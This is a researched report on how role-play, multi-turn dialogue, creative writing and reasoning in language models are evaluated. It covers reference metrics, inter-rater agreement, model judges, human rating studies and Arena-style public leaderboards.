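# Evaluating role-play, multi-turn dialogue, creative writing and logical reasoning in language models

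## Why these abilities have no answer key

People usually measure how good a language model is with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Benchmarks work well when someone can write down the right answer to each task beforehand, but much less well for writing a story, playing a character, holding a long conversation, or reasoning validly from premises to a conclusion. To score these four abilities, researchers have tried substitutes for the missing answers, including paid raters, public votes and other language models, and each introduces errors of its own.

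### Scoring with a key

An answer key is a stored correct answer or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For a multiple-choice item the key is a letter, and for a school maths problem it is a number. For a programming task it is usually a unit test, a short program that runs the model's code on chosen inputs and checks the output. Any code that passes the test counts as correct. In each case, someone has to exercise judgement only when writing the item, and all later scoring is mechanical.

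In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used it alone. Only 17.1% used a model judge, meaning a language model prompted to score other models' outputs, and 13.0% used human ratings. Their corpus ends in 2024, so the share using model judges may well be higher now.

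Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and found 16 whose stored answer was incorrect or physically impossible. One question on metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The stored answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it was marked wrong though its reasoning was not at fault. A careful reviewer can correct errors like these and rescore every model.

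### Comparing with a reference text

Translation is an intermediate case. Two competent translations of a sentence seldom match exactly, but they tend to share many words, so a program can measure how far a new translation overlaps with one that a person wrote. BLEU, a metric that dates from 2002, does this by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

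$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counting each one at most as often as the reference contains it. That cap stops an output from scoring well by repeating "the". BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it falls below 1. Without it, a very short output could score high on a few safe words. Most users set N to 4. ROUGE is a similar family of scores for summaries. One variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

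The assumption behind both metrics fails in conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which John, asked what to do that evening, suggests a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are sensible, but they have nine words each and none in common, so $p_1$, BLEU and ROUGE-L are all 0. Changing "hate" to "love" in the reference reply makes it nonsense, because the speaker claims to love films and then turns one down. But eight of the new reply's nine words match the reference, as do six of its eight word pairs, so its BLEU score with N = 2 is √(8/9 × 6/8), or about 0.82.

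Liu and colleagues also collected human ratings of replies from several dialogue systems and compared them with the metrics. On casual Twitter conversations, the best BLEU variant had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. ROUGE reached 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric's correlation differed reliably from zero. Erratic human ratings don't explain these low correlations, because when the researchers split the judges into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. On Twitter, BLEU also gave clearly higher scores to replies whose length was close to that of the reference, while human ratings hardly varied with this difference in length.

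Storing more references helps in translation, where writers can easily supply further versions, but *deltaBLEU* (2015) calls this approach "more questionable" for subjective tasks such as conversation. It proposes mining candidate replies from real conversations and having judges rate each one. This requires a good deal of new human judgement, which the metric was meant to avoid, and according to Liu and colleagues, the resulting scores had only a weak to moderate correlation with human opinion. Statistics that need no reference text don't solve the problem for fiction either. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found that they had near-zero correlations with human ratings of short stories.

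### What blocks automatic scoring in each ability

Two good stories written from the same prompt may have nothing else in common, so a reference story is of little use as a standard. A list of the qualities that good stories have is more promising, but it can omit the quality that makes a particular story good. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) discusses a 2026 preprint in which Zou and Xu argue that strong creative work can be valuable in ways that nobody anticipated when the criteria were written.

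Readers also differ in what they value. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's preferences as a set of weights on measurable features of a text, and finds two main types of reader. One type, mostly lay readers, favors accessible and linguistically rich prose. Readers with different weights may prefer different stories from the same pair, which helps explain why earlier studies of AI fiction reached opposite verdicts. Judgments of writing are not only a matter of taste, however. Psychologists of creativity have long asked experts to rate work independently, and a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found very high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories.

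In role-play, a model has to be true to its character and also satisfy the person playing along. An answer key can cover some facts about the character, such as where Sherlock Holmes lives or who his friends are, but much less of what will satisfy the user. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that a slow, gradual relationship may delight one user and seem a weakness to another who came for conflict. In the study, five volunteers rated a role-playing model turn by turn, for 5,133 turns in all, and a program used each person's ratings to write a personal rubric, a list of marking criteria. On conversations held back for testing, the personal rubrics matched the volunteers' own ratings better on average than a single general rubric did. Five people are a small sample, but the finding fits the point that the same performance can succeed with one user and fail with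 another.

Dialogue in general is hard to evaluate because only the opening can be the same for every model. After that, each reply changes what the partner says next. Many benchmarks get around this by storing a conversation and asking every model to continue it. Zhu and colleagues tested how this affects scores. They took five real role-play conversations of more than twenty turns, kept the user's lines, and rewrote the character's lines in a better and a worse version. Four models then continued each version. Their mean score rose by about 0.21 on a five-point scale after the better lines and fell by about 0.13 after the worse ones, so about a third of a point depended on text the models had not written. If all models are given the same history, their ranking may stay the same, but the scores measure how well each model continues somebody else's conversation.

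Designers can write something close to an answer key for a stored conversation when they ask a narrow enough question. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 Chinese test dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, each ending in a request whose correct answer follows from what came before. In one, the user mentions a cat early on and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep. Any answer that includes lilies fails, because lilies are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5, the strongest of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. This is a good test of whether a model keeps track of a conversation, but it doesn't test whether the model can conduct one, because the model writes only the last reply.

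Problems in physics or mathematics often have a checkable answer, but a right answer can rest on a wrong argument, so an answer key is not enough to evaluate reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three frontier models to 79 of the physics questions and labelled the first false step, if any, in each. An answer key would give full marks to the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, but 24 of them, nearly one in six, contained an error along the way.

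The steps themselves are much harder to mark. A problem can have many valid derivations, so there is no stored list of steps to match, and competent readers disagree on where a bad derivation goes wrong. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error. Allowing a difference of one step raised the second figure to 64%. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that models and people both let bad arguments through when grading solutions with correct answers and deliberately damaged reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of an argument in a formal language, but most of the reasoning that people ask of a model is in ordinary prose.

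### Reliability, validity and kappa

Without an answer key, a person or an automated method has to judge each output, and that judge needs testing too. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, on another day or with another rater. Validity is how far it captures the quality it is meant to capture. BLEU is perfectly reliable, because computing it twice on the same texts gives the same number, but on the Ubuntu conversations it gave no usable information about which replies people thought good. A completely unreliable measure cannot be valid, because a score that changes at random from one run to the next cannot track quality.

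Validity is the harder of the two to establish. Reasoning ability and writing skill are what social scientists call constructs, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as theoretical quantities that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. The evidence for validity therefore has to be indirect. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), so a model that does better than average on one mathematics benchmark should do so on another. A test should also correlate less strongly with tests of something else. A creative-writing score that followed story length as closely as it followed expert opinion would lack this discriminant validity. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

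For open-ended tasks, meaning tasks with many acceptable outputs that differ from one another, the evidence is mostly agreement with human raters. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading, because two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

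Suppose two raters compare pairs of stories, each picks the left-hand story half the time, and they agree on 73% of the pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. Now suppose two raters label single stories "good" or "bad", each says "good" 90% of the time, and they agree on 85% of the stories. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The raters in the second example agree more often but have a much lower kappa, because nearly all of their agreement comes from both saying "good". Out of 200 stories, each rater calls 20 bad, but they both call the same story bad only 5 times, and random labelling at the same rates would produce about 2 such matches.

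Statisticians have criticised kappa for this sensitivity to lopsided labels, since it can be low even when raters rarely disagree. Kappa is best read alongside the raw percentage agreement and the share of each label. The problem mostly goes away with balanced choices such as pairwise comparison, where a rater picks the better of two outputs.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had master's-level training in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Asked which of two excerpts was better written, the trained readers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.41 and the general readers at 0.08. When the AI text came from prompting alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers favoured the AI ones. An automatic score therefore cannot agree closely with both groups, and whoever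 builds one has to decide which group's judgement it should predict. General readers agree so little with one another that they offer hardly any shared judgement to predict.

### MT-Bench and what replaced it

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early attempt to score open-ended tasks automatically. The test has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. Three of the categories are abilities covered in this report (writing, role-play and reasoning), and the others are extraction, maths, coding and two kinds of general knowledge. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The second request is the same whatever the model wrote first, which keeps the test's input fixed but makes the conversation very short. Zheng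 and colleagues considered overlap metrics ineffective for such questions and a rule-based scoring program extremely hard to write, so they had GPT-4, then among the strongest models, mark each turn out of ten. A model's result was the average of its 160 marks.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's judgements with about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. On first turns, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the rates were 66% and 63%. Correcting for chance as kappa does, with flat chance rates of 50% without ties and 33% with them, gives about 0.70 and 0.62 without ties and 0.49 and 0.45 with them. GPT-4 therefore agreed with humans about as often as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very strong. The six models compared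 ranged from weak to very strong, and agreement rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so easy cases raised the average.

As a judge, GPT-4 had particular trouble with questions that have a definite answer. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. The failures dropped to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand, which served as something like an answer key.

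MT-Bench scores soon approached the maximum of ten. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 in 2023, and Ye and colleagues report that frontier models now exceed nine. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) counted how many pairs of 20 leading models each benchmark could separate, meaning that their error bars did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, while the paper's own replacement, Arena-Hard, separated 87.4%. Arena-Hard consists of 500 demanding prompts that a model selected from users' questions on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. A model judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more often saturated.

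Arena-Hard replaced MT-Bench for ranking general chatbots, but it left out part of what MT-Bench had tried to cover. Li and colleagues filtered out all multi-turn conversations, and their selection criteria favoured well-defined technical problems. Other benchmarks test dialogue, using longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) traces these from MT-Bench through MT-Bench-101, which tests 13 abilities in conversations of up to six turns. *SEQUOR* itself runs to 50 turns and tests whether a model keeps to instructions that change along the way. It still relies on a model judge without reference answers, as MT-Bench did.

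## Human raters

Researchers check automatic scores for open-ended tasks against human judgements, so any flaw in collecting those judgements affects the work based on them. They must decide who judges, what the judges see and how to combine the answers, and some of these decisions can reverse the result.

### Running a human evaluation

Researchers often hire lay raters through online marketplaces such as Prolific, which can filter people by country, language or education. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) compared stories by 60 language models with stories by 60 people. Each story had at most five sentences and had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The study's 96 lay raters all lived in the UK, spoke fluent English and had finished secondary school. Expert raters are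 scarcer, and the study had two, both graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience.

Ismayilzada and colleagues gave their raters written definitions of creativity, novelty, surprise and effectiveness, and collected a separate rating for each. Separate ratings help because a story can be surprising without being effective. Definitions make the ratings easier to compare, but they also partly replace the raters' own ideas of creativity with the researchers'.

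Raters usually score texts on a short numerical scale. Harvard University's *Let Me Tell You a Story* describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, in which raters scored stories from 1 (very uncreative) to 5 (very creative). Ratings are quick because each rater reads a story once, and they show whether a story is good as well as whether it beats another. But one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because raters only put two texts in order. It needs many more judgements, though, since stories by 60 models on one prompt form 1,770 pairs, and it doesn't show whether the better story in a pair is good.

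Blinding means hiding who wrote each text. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. Farrell labelled the stories with shapes, because numbers or letters might suggest a ranking, and told participants that none, some or all of the stories might be machine-written. The readers slightly preferred the ChatGPT stories, but 20 readers and three stories are too few to draw firm conclusions. When raters compare two texts side by side, researchers also randomise which one appears on the left, in case raters favour one side.

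The number of raters per item depends on how reliable one rater is. A standard result in psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of a single rater and $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters. If $r_1$ is 0.5, averaging four raters raises reliability to 0.8. If $r_1$ is 0.2, five raters reach only 0.56, and it takes sixteen to reach 0.8. The formula assumes that the raters are judging the same quality and make independent mistakes. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected five lay ratings per story, which they describe as the minimum for reliable creativity judgements by non-experts. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the stories and not from the raters. Across questions,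 it ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay raters and from 0.62 to 0.90 for the two graduate students.

Researchers then have to combine several ratings into one. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 have a mean of 3.4 and a median of 4. Ismayilzada and colleagues used the median for lay raters, to limit the influence of outliers, and the mean for the graduate students. The median reduces the effect of one careless rater, but it can also hide a real flaw that only one rater noticed, such as an ending that makes no sense.

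Adjudication is the last step, in which raters who disagree discuss the item or another rater decides. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, two coders separately categorized people's reasons for believing that a text was written by a human. Their kappa was 0.935 before discussion and 1.0 after. Only the first figure measures reliability, because coders who settle every difference always end in perfect agreement. Discussion works well for sorting, where a disagreement often means that someone misread an item, but when raters judge stories, they may simply adopt the more confident rater's view.

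### Consensual assessment

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, in which judges rate creative work without discussing it with each other. Ismayilzada and colleagues call it the most common way of evaluating creativity. The technique assumes that nobody can define creativity well enough to write scoring rules for it, but that people who know a field can recognise it.

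In Amabile's version, the judges have experience in the field and work alone. The researcher doesn't train them or give them a definition of creativity. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and rates them relative to one another, not against an ideal. The researcher calculates how closely the judges agree. The average rating counts as the measure of creativity for that set of works only if agreement is high.

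The judges must be independent because their agreement is the only evidence that they are responding to something in the work. Judges who have conferred or followed the same checklist could agree for that reason alone. Ismayilzada and colleagues say they followed the technique, but their written definitions depart from the original version and may account for some of the agreement.

The technique's main weakness is that it treats agreement between experts as if it showed their ratings were valid, but experts can agree because they share a fashion or a blind spot. It also does not specify who counts as an expert. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that researchers dispute how much expertise a judge needs, though most of the evidence favours experts or near-experts over novices.

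### Expert and lay raters

The clearest evidence that the choice of rater matters comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. As the previous section described, its 28 trained readers disagreed with its 516 general readers about AI prose produced by prompting alone. Both groups compared excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers with master's-level training wrote the human excerpts, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the AI ones. Readers saw one of each, without labels, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

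The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time. They collected 10,920 judgements in all. The table gives the odds ratios (above 1 favours the AI) and the share of pairs in which readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Readers | Question | AI with prompting only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
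| Trained | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were because each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. It divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one, and in a forced choice between two texts those odds are reciprocals. If readers pick the AI excerpt 58% of the time, the odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the ratio is about 1.9. The percentages in the prompting column come from reversing this calculation, while those in the fine-tuning column are the study's own estimates. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers still chose the AI excerpt in about a quarter of pairs.

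Fine-tuning changed the trained readers' verdict and raised their agreement on writing quality from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67. The general readers' kappa rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. Favouring fellow writers can't fully explain their judgments, because they preferred the fine-tuned model's prose.

The general readers' average is also meaningful despite their low kappa. Suppose every reader has a 57% chance of choosing the AI excerpt in any pair, whatever the excerpts are like. Two readers will then agree on 51% of pairs, exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. With thousands of votes, the group's preference for AI prose will still be clear. An average like this can show which source a population prefers, but not which particular excerpt is good.

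Ismayilzada and colleagues also found that lay raters and graduate students disagreed. Lay raters judged the models' stories more creative than the human ones, as did the three model judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The graduate students' ratings instead agreed with automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity, on which the human stories did better. Lay ratings depended on linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, while the graduate students paid more attention to the range of meaning. The graduate students were also much better at telling which stories came from a model.

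Expertise may not explain all of this gap. The graduate students each read all 431 stories, whereas the lay raters split 273 stories at five ratings each, so each person read about 14. The models' stories were repetitive. They used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. Raters who read hundreds of stories will notice this, but those who read 14 may not. The repetition matters to a publisher or a benchmark designer, though not to a reader who wants one story.

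### Authorship labels

Raters also respond to what they believe about a text. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg tested this in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote three others with similar themes. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who wrote it. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

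Il Foglio, in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), reported that readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by about 3%, so the text mattered more than the label. ChatGPT stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings. A further 905 adults read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, no better than chance overall. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said the same about fiction did not.

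The study had many readers but few stories. More readers make each story's average rating more precise, but they don't show that ChatGPT's stories are better than people's in general. Three different human stories might have reversed the 6% difference. The choice of stories matters less for the label effect, because the same story appeared under both labels.

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) studied labels on a larger scale, in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five experiments, everyone read text from ChatGPT, and only the stated author varied. In one, 1,342 people read a short poem attributed to either "a poet" or ChatGPT, and rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment from 1 to 7. All three ratings were lower under the ChatGPT label. The researchers then varied the material, using prose as well as verse, emotional and neutral subjects, and human, animal and alien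 characters. They also tried to reduce the penalty by telling readers what AI can do, making the AI seem more human, and saying that a person had been involved. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes the bias as persistent and difficult to reduce.

The penalty for labeling a story as AI-written is fairly small, and single experiments can miss parts of it. One with 2,755 participants found a reliable drop in enjoyment but not in quality or creativity. Another, which used GPT-4 stories and 2,753 participants, found a reliable drop in all three. Perceived effort seems to explain much of the penalty. In one experiment, the AI label raised ratings after the researchers adjusted for how much effort readers thought had gone into the story.

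People may rate a story lower without behaving differently toward it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a GPT-4 story labeled as written by either a human or an AI, then let them pay or do some work to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story but did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay. An evaluation therefore has to specify whether it is trying to measure people's stated opinions of a story or their willingness to read it.

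Hiding the label may not be enough to blind expert raters to whether a text is AI-written. With prompted AI excerpts, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the more strongly an AI-detection program flagged a text, the less often trained readers chose it. General readers' choices were much less closely related to the detector's results. Trained readers may have recognised AI prose and marked it down, or they may have disliked the clichés that also led the detector to flag it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link, so both explanations remain possible.

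### Disagreement as information

Researchers usually treat disagreement between raters as error and average it out. Some think this is a mistake for creative work. One group released a benchmark in June 2026 based on about 15,000 judgements by professionals in five creative fields, mostly visual. It covers three stages of a project: first ideas, mock-ups and refinement. The professionals compared outputs in pairs, rated them for visual appeal, usability and how well they followed the brief, and explained their choices.

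Professionals tended to agree on verifiable qualities, such as technical correctness and whether a layout leads the eye to the important parts. They tended to disagree about aesthetic direction and how much conceptual risk to take. No model was best at every stage. The researchers argue that developers should build models to get the answer right where professionals agree and to let the user steer where they differ. A single quality score does not distinguish between these cases.

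One argument for averaging ratings even when raters disagree is that a benchmark needs a ranking. Users have to pick one model, and developers who train on human preferences need a number to improve. An average also fairly summarises differing ratings, as long as nobody mistakes it for a consensus.

Raters' preferences can't always be combined into a single ranking. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of readers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Any order of the three contradicts a majority, so a published ranking would include a choice that the raters didn't make.

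Disagreement between raters is informative if it is stable. If a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair a month later, while still disagreeing with colleagues, the difference reflects taste. If the rater's own choices change, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging is appropriate. A low kappa between raters doesn't show which is the case, so an evaluation needs to show raters some items twice. The success of personal rubrics in the role-play study by Zhu and colleagues is some evidence for stable taste in text. But that evidence comes from five people, and the professionals' judgements mostly concern images and layouts, so it is still unclear how much of the disagreement about prose is taste.

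A reasonable compromise is to publish a ranking for each question and each kind of reader, along with the level of agreement behind it. The table above separates the results for AI prose this way, but a complete version would also list the kappa for each result. If all 544 readers had been pooled, the general readers would have dominated the result because there were more of them.

### Cost, fatigue and raters who use chatbots

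Human evaluation is slow, and its cost rises with the length of the texts. Farrell's three stories took an estimated 24 minutes to read, but the session lasted about 50 because participants also had to write comments. For 20 people, that is nearly 17 hours of work to compare three stories. Abel and Johnson paid $2.50 for a 12-minute task, or $12.50 an hour. At that rate, comparing 20 models on 100 prompts, with five raters per story and three minutes per rating, would take 500 hours and cost $6,250 before the marketplace's fees. Much of this cost recurs with each new model. A 100,000-word novel would take each rater more than eight hours to read, which helps explain why so many studies use excerpts or stories of a few sentences.

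Fatigue also makes raters less accurate. In an experiment where 1,054 people judged whether texts came from a person or a machine, accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row. That threshold is rough, because the participants made only 2,318 judgements in total, so at most 43 of them can have reached 30. Fatigue is likely to be a bigger problem for experts, because there are few of them to share the work. The two graduate students who read 431 stories each answered five questions per story, which comes to more than 2,000 answers per student. Researchers can spread the work over several days, shuffle the order so that fatigue doesn't always affect the ratings of the same model, and repeat some early items at the end to check whether the ratings have drifted.

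Online raters may also answer without reading. Researchers usually guard against this with attention checks, such as questions with obvious answers that careless participants get wrong. About 6% of Abel and Johnson's participants failed an attention or bot check, and Raj and colleagues dropped about 4% and 7% of participants in two of their experiments. Researchers also used to ask for a written answer because random clicking cannot produce one, but participants can now have a chatbot write it.

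Many online workers were using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise a text, and estimated from keystroke records and a detection program that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Attention checks offer little protection against a capable model. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to answer surveys, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

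Summarising is tedious, so crowd workers may be more likely to hand it to a chatbot than a choice between two stories. But cheating on the choice would be harder to detect, because a vote leaves only a click to inspect. Copied answers would probably also make the ratings look more reliable, since the model judges in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues agreed with one another more closely (intraclass correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 on the creative qualities) than the lay raters did. The ratings would also reflect the chatbot's preferences. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that authorship labels influenced AI models' judgements of creative writing 2.5 times as strongly as people's.

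## Public voting and leaderboards

Instead of paying raters, researchers can let the public compare models. The best-known site for this began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in 2026. Its rankings show which models visitors prefer, and much of the debate about them concerns how far those preferences differ from model quality.

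### From votes to scores

In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one, for a tie or for "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. The researchers set no prompts of their own, so that the questions would resemble the ones people really ask. They also filter out conversations that mention a model's or company's name, since these could reveal which model is answering.

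By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single reply from each model and revealed little about long dialogue.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model a single number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two models' strengths. On Arena's scale, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of models A and B:

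$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

Models with equal scores each win half the time. If model A is 100 points ahead of model B, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. A lead of 200 points raises that to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess ratings and doesn't affect the order of the models.

A program computes the scores by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives less weight to each vote on a pair that the site shows often, so that frequent match-ups don't dominate. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 50 points to every model's score wouldn't change any prediction. The scores therefore can't show whether people are happier with chatbots in general. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to argue that people's standards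 have risen, a change that relative scores would not reflect.

Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates both players' scores after each game. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison in which Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings that users chose. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when every model had played about the same number of battles; otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in competitive video gaming, gave the most consistent results.

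A single strength score per model also can't represent circular preferences, like those for the three stories in the previous section. If votes on three models followed that pattern, a Bradley-Terry fit would give the models equal scores and predict an even split for every pair, when the real split is two to one.

### Uncertainty and category rankings

Each score has a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the score might have differed with another sample of votes. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a rank spread, the range of ranks a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

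A model's rank can be very uncertain when it has few votes. In a table from December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a Baidu model first with a score of 1,503, based on only 179 votes. The score's interval was plus or minus 47 points, and the model's rank spread ran from 1 to 38. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so cutting this one to a tenth of its width would take about 100 times as many votes.

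Arena also sorts prompts into categories and ranks the models on each. In November 2025 it added an "expert" ranking, based on the 5.5% of prompts that showed the most depth and specificity, and eight occupational rankings, including one for writing, literature and language. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 425 models in its older creative writing category, based on 1,508,322 votes, six times as many as the whole site had in January 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 1,525, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 1,521 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,518.

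Those gaps are tiny. With a four-point lead, Fable 5.2 should beat Argon in 50.6% of battles, and even the fifteenth model, 43 points behind, should win 44% of its battles against the leader. Based on the December 2025 intervals, the top two would each need close to 100,000 votes before their intervals stopped overlapping. The ranking does separate strong models from weak ones. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, is 259 points behind the leader and should win about 18% of their battles.

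Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' judgements on the site's general mix of questions. But general readers and trained writers can disagree about prose, as the section on human raters described, so the creative-writing ranking is better evidence of popular taste than of literary quality.

### Style control

In 2024 some users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were rewarding length and formatting. They added these to the Bradley-Terry fit as extra variables:

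$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here the $\beta$s are the models' strengths, in different units from the published scores. Each $z$ measures how the two answers differ in one feature of style, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates the $\gamma$s together with the strengths. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens (the word pieces that models process) divided by the two answers' total. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

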